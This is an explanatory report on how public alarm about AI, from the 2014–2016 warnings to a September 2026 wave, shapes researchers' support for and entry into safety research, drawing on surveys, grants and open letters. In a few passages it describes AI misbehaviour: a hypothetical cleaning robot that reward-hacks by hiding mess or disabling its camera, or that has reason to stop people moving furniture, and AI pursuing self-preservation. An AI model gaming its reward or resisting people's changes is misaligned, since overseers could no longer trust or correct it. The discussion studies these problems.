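# How public alarm about AI shapes researchers' willingness to work on safety

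## What public alarm could do to researchers, and how to tell

Public alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) means a period when warnings of serious harm from the technology get wide attention from the press and the public. Such periods have recurred since 2014. The largest came in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Many of the warnings concern existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. AI researchers are better placed than most people to act on these warnings. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that researchers influence how AI is governed through their work, their advocacy and their choice of employer.

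Public alarm could push researchers toward safety work or away from it. A doctoral student who had never thought about the dangers of advanced AI may read a warning from a famous scientist, look into it and change topic. Another student, who spends the day debugging a model, may find the same warning absurd and avoid anyone who repeats it. Both reactions could happen in the same laboratory, so we need evidence to determine the net effect.

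### Safety, ethics and capabilities

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, especially powerful future ones, from causing serious unintended harm. It typically studies problems such as reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how its success is scored, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. AI ethics research studies how AI harms people and groups, such as through bias, surveillance and labour abuses, and focuses mostly on systems already in use. Capabilities research, by far the largest of the three, aims mainly to make AI systems more capable.

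AI safety and AI ethics research come from different intellectual traditions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace safety research to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the effective altruism movement, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. The two groups also diagnose failures differently. If a hiring tool rejected qualified women, a safety researcher would tend to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher would ask whose interests the objective served and what history the data reflected.

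The two fields overlap, though. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by their keywords and found that about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which defined safety research as AI-related work aimed primarily at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities. One of the two versions of the question gave reducing bias as an example, which many people would consider ethics, but answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. A respondent who wants "more safety research" may therefore have either field in mind.

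### Support, willingness and entry

When public alarm spreads, researchers' stated support for safety research, their willingness to do it, and their entry into the field can each rise or fall. Stated support means saying that safety research deserves more priority, which doesn't commit the researcher to anything. Willingness means being ready to do the work oneself. A stated intention is evidence of willingness, and a step such as submitting an application is better evidence. Entry means actually moving into safety research by taking a job or fellowship or by changing one's research agenda.

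Considering safety important, being willing to work on it and actually working on it do not always go together. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, most respondents called the alignment problem (roughly, that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want) very important or among the most important in the field, yet they did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on today than other problems. A willing researcher can apply for five safety posts and get none. A company can also reassign a team to safety work that nobody on the team asked for.

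A backlash occurs when public alarm itself turns people against safety research or its advocates. A researcher who thought existential risk was silly in 2012 and still thinks so has not joined a backlash, however loudly he now says it.

### How alarm could draw researchers in

The simplest possibility is that alarm makes researchers aware of the problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar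 with such ideas. This fits the view that knowledge brings concern, though worried people may instead read more about what worries them. If lack of awareness keeps researchers out of safety work, familiarity should rise after a wave of alarm, mostly among those who knew least, and people new to the field should name news coverage when asked what first interested them in it. Later waves should also have less effect than earlier ones, because more researchers would already know about the problem.

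Alarm could also make safety a more respectable research topic. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important because they expect colleagues not to value it and reviewers to reject it. Their survey asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with various statements. It then asked them to guess what share of their peers would agree, choosing among five bands of twenty percentage points. Respondents greatly overestimated, for example, how many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field. The figures are rough, since the survey had only 327 qualifying respondents, about 5% of those eligible, but the same method could test whether alarm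 makes safety more respectable. If it does, researchers' own views of safety may hardly change while their estimates of how many peers value it rise, and junior researchers should change topic more than tenured ones.

The effect of public alarm should also depend on who voices it. Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, argues that respected messengers and social norms inside the field can make researchers want to pursue beneficial designs. If so, a statement from a senior machine-learning researcher should motivate them more than a stranger's viral post, even one that reaches far more people.

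Finally, alarm may bring money and jobs. Donors, governments and companies respond to it by funding new posts, and some of the people who fill them have not changed their opinions. Entry would then lag behind the alarm by however long it takes to set up a grant or a team, and would follow the number of openings. The ratio of applicants to posts helps distinguish this effect from a rise in willingness. It should fall if only the posts multiply, and rise if willingness grows without new posts.

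### How alarm could put researchers off

If the public associates AI safety with film robots, or with speakers whom researchers regard as cranks, some researchers will avoid the subject to protect their reputations. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) used an open question in mid-2024 to ask AI researchers what one thing about AI worried them most. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 5% named hype. One of those who named hype complained that people see AI as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another respondent dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000 and worried instead about armies and profit-hungry corporations. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

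Irritation of this sort is clearly common, but it may not keep anyone out of safety research, because a person can dislike the headlines and still study how models fail. The telling sign would be researchers avoiding the safety label after a wave of alarm, either by calling the same technical work robustness or reliability, or by telling interviewers that they dropped a safety topic because of how it looked.

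Public alarm could also make researchers resent outside critics. Baum warns that pressure from outside a research community can backfire, just as a ban on flag burning might lead people to burn more flags in protest. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, has a somewhat resentful tone. It expresses respect for anyone who sincerely fears extinction, while deeply disagreeing with them, and directs its anger at an "anti-AI coalition" that surveys the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. If resentment is the cause, we would expect researchers to be more hostile to the advocates than to the technical problems, and to react less harshly to a warning from a colleague than to the same warning from a campaigner.

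Resentment is hard to tell apart from fear of lost funding or of restrictions on one's work. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* described several prominent researchers pushing back hard once the warnings had begun to influence the public debate, a week after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Either motive would explain that timing. If researchers fear for their funding, opposition should also be concentrated among people whose income depends on fast progress. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their salaries may shape their views, or people who worry less may be more willing to join companies, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

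Group loyalty is the last of these. Once a topic becomes a public fight, researchers may take their position from their camp. Field notes that the debate now includes name-calling, such as "doomer" and "accelerationist". Some ethics researchers argue that talk of existential risk takes attention or money from harms AI already does, and a wave of alarm gives them fresh reason to say so. This kind of loyalty should affect who works with whom. Roytburg and Miller found that most co-authorships between 2020 and 2025 stayed within one community, but we can't tell from a single figure for the whole period whether alarm widened the gap. A drop in joint papers between the communities after a wave of alarm, allowing for the time papers take to appear, would suggest that it did, but checking this would require yearly figures.

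These forces could operate together. If alarm made a tenth of researchers more favourable towards safety work and another tenth less favourable by the same amount, the average would not change even though opinion had become more divided. Detecting this requires measuring the spread of opinion as well as the average.

### Advances in AI as a common cause

Applications to safety programmes may rise the year after public alarm does without the alarm having caused it, because advances in AI both frighten the public and change researchers' careers directly. A student who uses a powerful new model every day may switch to safety because of what she has seen it do, even if she has never read an open letter warning about AI. The same advances attract investment, some of which pays for safety posts. This confounding affects nearly all the evidence on the subject.

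The 2023 ESPAI shows how hard it is to separate the effects of public alarm from those of AI progress. Grace and colleagues ran the survey in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and after two widely publicized letters about AI risk, so any change since their 2022 survey could be partly due to either. In September 2026, alarm and progress came even closer together. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, covered both the surge of attention after the resignation and OpenAI's release of its GPT-6 Astra model in one issue of a newsletter. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that AI breakthroughs and incidents earlier that year had primed the public for alarm. If so, the technology helped cause the alarm, which makes it hard to subtract the effect of one from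 the other.

Growth in the safety field may also cause public alarm, because a larger field has more people who can issue warnings.

Some comparisons can help separate the effect of public alarm from that of progress in AI. One can look at the weeks around a warning that coincided with no major release, or compare researchers who had the same models but saw different amounts of press coverage. One can also ask people why they entered safety research, although they tend to remember their reasons as tidier than they were. A randomized experiment rules out progress in AI as an explanation for differences between groups. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario and a neutral news article, and asked how much they agreed with the same nine statements before and after. However, the groups were small, with 111 people divided four ways,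 and the study measured stated support minutes after reading, not whether anyone changed jobs.

### Beliefs that spread by repetition

The size of a wave of alarm is also a poor guide to how good the argument for it is. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe a self-reinforcing process in which people find a belief more plausible because they encounter it more often. The process relies on the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people talk about a striking event, the danger becomes easier to imagine, so more people voice concern and others hear about it more often.

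People keep such an availability cascade going for two reasons. Some lack information of their own and take others' apparent beliefs as evidence. Others want approval or fear censure, so they voice agreement whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein stress that learning from others is not irrational, and that campaigns that set off cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They can also produce lasting and widespread error. The process is the same whether the belief is true or false, and Lichtenberg (2026) applies this point to the September 2026 wave in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

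Researchers should be somewhat protected against the first motive, since Kuran and Sunstein expect people with considerable information of their own to be harder to sway. Their expertise doesn't protect them against the wish for approval. Cascades can also be confined to one group, so alarm might become the expected opinion in a safety team while scorn for it becomes the expected opinion in a nearby capabilities team. If researchers say one thing under their own names and another anonymously, that would point to social pressure of this kind.

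Cascades can help measure the effect of alarm because part of a wave's size is luck, such as which accounts share a post early on, and that luck is unrelated to the state of AI. Lichtenberg compares resignations that carried similar messages but whose announcements drew from about 1 million to more than 100 million views. If the number of people entering safety work varied with a warning's reach, even among warnings issued at similar moments in AI's progress, that would be decent evidence that alarm itself has an effect. The difficulty is that the public mood also changed between those posts, partly because of anger about data centres.

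### Why surveys and head counts can disagree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 50,000 AI researchers, of whom 250 work on safety. If a wave of alarm moved 1 in 200 of all researchers into safety, 250 people would join and the field would double. The real field is roughly similar in size. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there were about 300 full-time technical safety staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, based on organisations' team pages, LinkedIn and a fair amount of guesswork.

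Suppose a survey reaches 2,778 of the 50,000, the number who took the 2023 ESPAI, and 70% of them say safety deserves more priority. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 2,778), or about 1.7 percentage points either way. Even if all 250 entrants had newly adopted this view, support would rise by only half a point, to 70.5%, and the survey could not detect it. The margin in the actual ESPAI was wider, at about 2.5 points, because only 1,329 people were asked about priority.

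Asking respondents directly whether they work on safety looks more promising, but it is vulnerable to non-response bias, which a larger sample would not fix. If everyone is equally likely to answer, the survey should find about 14 safety researchers before the wave and 28 after it, a difference slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce. But ESPAI had a response rate of 15%, and people who work on safety may well be keener than others to fill in a questionnaire about AI risk. If they were twice as likely to respond, the first survey would already have found about 28 of them, before anyone had moved into safety work.

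A count of jobs and fellowships would easily pick up the 250 but miss almost everything else. Suppose the same wave turned 2,500 other researchers, 5% of the profession, from supporting more safety research to opposing it. None of them had worked on safety, so the count would still show a field that had doubled, while the survey would show support falling by about five points.

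## The first warnings to reach the press, 2014 to 2016, and how AI researchers answered

Public fear of AI worried some researchers years before the first wave of warnings. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a panel of 25 researchers to study the long-term future of AI. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited media coverage and "anxieties about AI" among scientists and the public as reasons for the study.

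The panel mostly wanted to reassure people. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. One group of panellists suggested both outreach about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and more attention to nearer problems. Yet the panellists thought that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, so they could support work that would later count as safety research without sharing the fear behind it.

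The panel's views in 2009 give a rough baseline for what came later. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni as panel members, and both became two of the best-known critics of the 2014–2016 warnings. Horvitz and Selman did not report individual opinions, but if Ng and Etzioni shared the panel's scepticism in 2009, their later criticism was not a backlash against the warnings.

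### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article in *The Independent*, prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. According to a University of Nottingham blog, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history". Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook, so the warning came partly from inside the field, although Hawking was by far the most famous of the four.

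That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom argued that such a machine could do enormous harm without malice if its designers specified its objective badly, and that people might be unable to stop or correct it. He compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb, a line that BioEdge quoted. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

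Much of the press coverage left out the argument about badly specified objectives. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published that December amid heavy media interest, tried to restore it. It explained that the concern was AI wiping out humanity as a side effect of something else, and that nobody serious expected a machine to "wake up" and want to kill us. Headline writers preferred the story of a hostile machine. Coverage of the AI safety grants that researchers won in 2015 included the Oxford Martin School's news story *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, in which Tegmark complained that the Terminator scenario "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Several years later, The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) said that Bostrom's book had had an outsized effect on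 the AI debate, and that some would call it fear-mongering.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the systems he and others were building to the dangers that Musk and Hawking described. He compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, with people dying of pollution there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (quoted in a forum post, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*). Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016 and thought job losses were the more realistic worry.

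Ng claimed that nobody could do useful work on dangerous AI so early, not that dangerous AI was impossible. The World Economic Forum article disagreed with him on this point. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than AI scientists typically expected, but still argued that research should begin, because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of work. So even people who thought the technology was 50 years away could disagree about whether a doctoral student should study its dangers now.

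Yann LeCun, who headed Facebook's AI laboratory, gave a different reason. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a Facebook post in which he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely because it would take "many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. City AM's *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* also quotes him as saying that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". On this view, safety is part of competent engineering and needs no field of its own. The analogy's weakness is that engineers already know how to build brakes for a car, while safety researchers doubted that anyone knew how to build the equivalent for a system more intelligent than its designers.

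Some researchers had a more practical reason to worry about hype. Investors had lost faith in AI twice before, in the "AI winters" of the mid-1970s and early 1990s, after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, interviewed 25 AI specialists based in the United Kingdom between 2017 and 2019. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), they report that hype may harm their research by leading people to expect, or fear, more than researchers can deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little to win funding. *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, a lecture abstract by Galanos, singles out specialists in symbolic AI, the older tradition that builds systems from explicit rules and logic, as wary because of past winters.

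The fear of losing funds also came up in public argument. In *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, accused Robert Atkinson, head of a technology-policy think tank, of appearing to suggest that researchers should hide risks rather than endanger their funding. This is an opponent's account of his position, and he was not an AI researcher. Galanos's interviews are better evidence that the worry was real, but they don't show that it explains the dismissals by Ng and LeCun. Both men gave technical reasons, and both worked for companies that were spending heavily on AI.

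David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who joined the field early in the deep learning boom and was already worried about extinction, describes in a memoir how less famous researchers received the subject. It is one participant's recollection, written about a decade later by a committed advocate. Krueger had hoped that Russell's support would settle whether serious people were concerned, but he recalls that colleagues dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the symbolic tradition that deep learning was displacing. As Krueger remembers it, the leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, all downplayed the risk at first. Bengio soon came to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should study it, but that the field had more pressing problems.

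If Krueger is right about Russell, the effect of a warning depended on whether it came from someone in the researchers' own part of AI. A famous AI professor like Russell would normally count as a respected insider, but a young deep-learning researcher in 2014 could still see him as an outsider.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and a mild letter

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, tried to reach researchers without publicity. In early January 2015 it brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet economists, lawyers and philosophers. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind among the scientific organisers. The organisers admitted no journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission.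 Musk and Bostrom spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction.

Selman spoke in the same session, and his slides (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*) describe how opinion had changed. At the time of the 2009 panel, warnings had come from outside AI and researchers had found them "too alarmist". Five years later, he thought, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. This is one man's impression, but he had co-chaired the panel and was well placed to compare. It suggests that technical progress did more than the recent publicity to make his colleagues take the long-term risks seriously.

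The meeting led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories said that AI was progressing steadily and could bring great benefits, perhaps even the end of disease and poverty. They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter mentions "potential pitfalls" but never uses the words "risk", "danger" or "safety". An accompanying document set out research topics from economics and law to computer security. The signatories also presented the 2009 panel as a forerunner, which made the letter look like a continuation of the field's own work.

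Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who signed the open letter, acknowledged in *Artificial intelligence* (2015) that almost anyone could agree with it, asking "who in their right mind would not want AI to be beneficial?" The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The number of signatures was close to 7,000 by the time AAAI's magazine reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter, and it later passed 8,000. Those totals include filmmakers, health-care workers and many others, so they are weak evidence of AI researchers' views.

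LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni all signed, as did Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky. LeCun and Etzioni publicly supported research on keeping AI beneficial and, within about a year and a half, publicly disputed that AI threatened humanity. The two positions are compatible, and the 2009 panel had also held both. A signature is therefore evidence of stated support for a broad kind of research, but it is almost no evidence of concern about extinction.

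The press covered the letter despite its restrained wording. The Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 newsletter* (2015) lists coverage by the BBC, *Wired*, the *Financial Times* and about a dozen other outlets.

### The first grants

On 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for a research programme. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to subjects such as economics, law and policy. Musk said he was responding to "leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", a stronger claim than the letter's wording supports. Even so, his donation is the clearest link in this period between public alarm and opportunities for researchers, because he was one of the people raising the alarm and he paid for the research himself.

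The institute asked for proposals at short notice. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that it received about 300 applications, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In July, Kumar (2015) announced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 teams, about one in eight applicants, had won a total of about $7 million.

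The 300 applications are better evidence of willingness than signatures on a letter. They show that many more people were ready to do this kind of work than the available money could support. It is harder to say how many applied because of the publicity. There had been no earlier open competition for such grants, so there is no earlier figure to compare with, and researchers who always need funding may apply to any programme that fits their work.

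The range of subjects also makes the count harder to interpret. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other grants went to a study of the economic effects of AI and a project on keeping AI-driven weapons under human control. Manuela Veloso, a former AAAI president, won one for making AI systems explain their decisions, and Tom Dietterich, its president at the time, won one for systems that notice when they are failing in an unfamiliar situation. Dietterich said that his project broke with traditional research, but a researcher could work on either topic without believing in an intelligence explosion.

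GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 to Musk's money. Its staff had decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. They were impressed by the applicants overall, but found significantly fewer very strong first-round proposals than the institute's polling of its reviewers had implied. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere. If so, the grants paid for some work that researchers were already willing and able to do.

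Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds, and deep learning, the fastest-growing part of the field, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. GiveWell did not get to ask those who withdrew, but its explanation is that applying may not have been worth the trouble. The application was long and the money modest, and the organisers had advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Deep-learning researchers also had attractive alternatives in industry by then, so their absence may reflect those alternatives more than their opinion of safety. Funding for safety research later grew far beyond these first grants.

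### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described safety as a set of ordinary machine-learning problems. The previous year, Amodei had helped the Open Philanthropy Project review the grant applications, and two of his co-authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico.

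The paper concerns accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of an AI system. Its running example is a cleaning robot:

- The robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, which is a harmful side effect of its task.
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may cover the mess up or switch off its own camera. This is reward hacking.
- Its owner cannot check every decision about what to throw away, so it must learn from limited supervision.
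- While trying out new ways to mop, it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Researchers could study all of these with existing systems. In the vase example, they could subtract a penalty from the robot's reward for changing its surroundings, making its total reward *r* − *λd*(*s*, *s*₀). Here *r* is the reward for cleaning, *d* measures how far the room's present state *s* is from its starting state *s*₀, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. But this robot would have a reason to stop anyone else from moving the furniture, because that would also increase *d*. Amodei and his colleagues suggested comparing the room instead with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. A student could test both versions in a simulated room within weeks.

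The example is a small version of Bostrom's worry, since a badly chosen objective gives the robot a reason to resist people. The authors saw no need to discuss superintelligence to make the point, and thought that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their approach also answered Ng and LeCun fairly directly. It offered engineering problems in present machines, which suited both researchers who thought it unproductive to study far-off machines and those who regarded safety as good engineering.

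Krueger credits the paper, along with the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference, with giving the subject some legitimacy. Around 2016, he recalls, other researchers began to mock it less openly and gave it about as much respect as other research topics. They remained uninterested in the possibility of extinction. When he told people at conferences that he worked on preventing AI from killing everyone, they would politely mention their own specialities, and he felt "like I'm in a cult". If his memory is accurate, the legitimacy seems to have come from technical work that avoided alarming claims, though earlier publicity had helped fund the field and bring its people together.

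### Etzioni's poll and the reply

By 2016 the two sides were also arguing about what AI experts believed. Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to press coverage of long-term risks and to Bostrom's use of expert surveys. That March, AAAI sent a one-question anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for significant contributions to the field over many years. The fellows were given Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

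AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%.

| Answer | Share | Approximate number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He added the last two rows and concluded that over 92% of respondents placed superintelligence beyond that horizon. His article appeared in *MIT Technology Review* that September. According to its subtitle, few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity.

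In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the most prominent advocates of safety research among the unworried. Bostrom too thought superintelligence might well arrive later than the experts he surveyed expected. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni's figures could also have supported a headline announcing that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

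Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked about harm. Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell answered the complaint that doomsayers ignore AI's benefits by arguing that nobody accuses nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of ignoring cheap electricity.

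Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point. Asking experts about dates cannot show whether they see a danger, let alone whether they want anyone to work on it. But the counter-evidence Dafoe and Russell used, a survey by Bostrom and a colleague, had a response rate of only 31% across several groups of experts. The rate was 64% at a conference on artificial general intelligence, where people probably took the subject more seriously, so non-response bias is a real possibility. Etzioni's poll reached only senior people, who were the least likely to change research topic whatever they thought. Neither survey included a question on whether safety research deserved more priority, but the first ESPAI, also in 2016, did.

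In his reply of 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The fellow's remark is slight evidence that some researchers resented the people who gave the warnings. Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter and evidently did not object to research on making AI robust.

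### Who gave the warnings

Baum theorized that outside pressure can backfire where respected messengers might succeed, which suggests why such resentment could matter. He thought that most efforts to promote beneficial AI relied on measures such as regulations and neglected how researchers would react to them. By the same reasoning, outsiders who raise alarm could alienate the researchers whose cooperation they need.

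Baum's evidence comes mainly from other fields, such as environmental protection, because there was so little research on promoting beneficial AI. He did not measure how AI researchers reacted to Musk or Hawking. The events of 2015 fit his theory, since LeCun and Etzioni signed a mildly worded letter from their peers and rejected the more alarming warnings. But the letter also made a much weaker claim than those warnings did. LeCun might have refused to sign a prediction of catastrophe even if a colleague had phrased it politely, so we can't attribute the difference to tone or messenger alone.

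In October 2016, Baum (2016) described AI experts as divided between those who wanted action on superintelligence now and those who thought the fear speculative and premature. He argued that some measures would serve both groups. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) called the two groups "futurists" and "presentists" and proposed ways to reconcile them. Krueger remembers a growing complaint in these years that talk of superintelligence was a distraction, and he dates the start of the rift between AI safety and AI ethics to that complaint.

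Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, put more weight on the messengers' lack of expertise. He assembled a chronology of press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traced their influence on government policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. He called figures such as Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", meaning people with authority in one field who pronounce on another, and found that AI specialists were largely absent from the debate. The chronology is direct evidence of who had the attention of the press and governments. It would be misleading as a description of everyone who was worried, because Russell helped to write one of the first warnings and the founders of DeepMind helped to organise the Puerto Rico meeting. It also does not show how the statements affected researchers' careers. Galanos recommended empirical work on how prominent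 commentators and the new institutes for studying future risks affect AI research in the long run.

The experience of Matthew Rahtz, a student in Zürich, suggests an effect that neither theory covers. He became interested in AI in about 2015 with unqualified excitement. *Truth in the 'Killer Robots' Angle?* (Rahtz, 2017) describes how the worries of economists, philosophers and the mass media gradually left him with "an ill-defined feeling of hesitation" about where the field was heading. He spent months trying to work out which concerns were justified and found it somewhat overwhelming. The publicity had made him uneasy about AI as a whole, which could as easily lead a student to leave the field as to work on its safety.

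## What researchers told surveys about safety research, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, two months after Etzioni's poll, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked with colleagues at Oxford and Yale to ask machine-learning researchers whether society should give safety research more priority. About half said it should. Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and AI Impacts repeated its own in the ESPAI rounds of 2022 and 2023. About seven in ten respondents said yes in the summer of 2022, and the share was almost the same in October 2023, after months of public alarm.

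### The question and the four samples

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with its current priority. The five possible answers ran from "much less" to "much more". The survey defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing AI's risks and gave four examples: making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, studying long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) and policy research on maximizing AI's public benefits.

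This definition is broad enough that an economist who studied how to spread the gains from AI would count as a safety researcher, even if she had never thought about human extinction.

| Survey | Dates | People contacted | Responses | "More" or "much more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 1,634 authors at the NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 (21%) | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019 | 3,030 authors at the same two conferences | 524 (17%) | 68% |
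| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | About 4,271 authors at the same two conferences | 738 (17%) | 69% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | 18,459 authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 70% |

NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML are leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions, so fewer people answered the safety question than the table suggests. In 2023, 1,329 people answered it.

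Sources differ on the share of researchers in the 2016 survey who wanted more safety research. AI Impacts counts 49%, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives 48%, with 12% wanting less, and Zhang and colleagues cite 47%. None of them explains the discrepancy, but the teams probably excluded different partial or faulty answers. In their paper on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues mention that cleaner data and small changes to their code had shifted one of the earlier forecasts by a year. The highest and lowest figures for 2016 differ by only about seven of the 352 respondents, so the discrepancy matters little.

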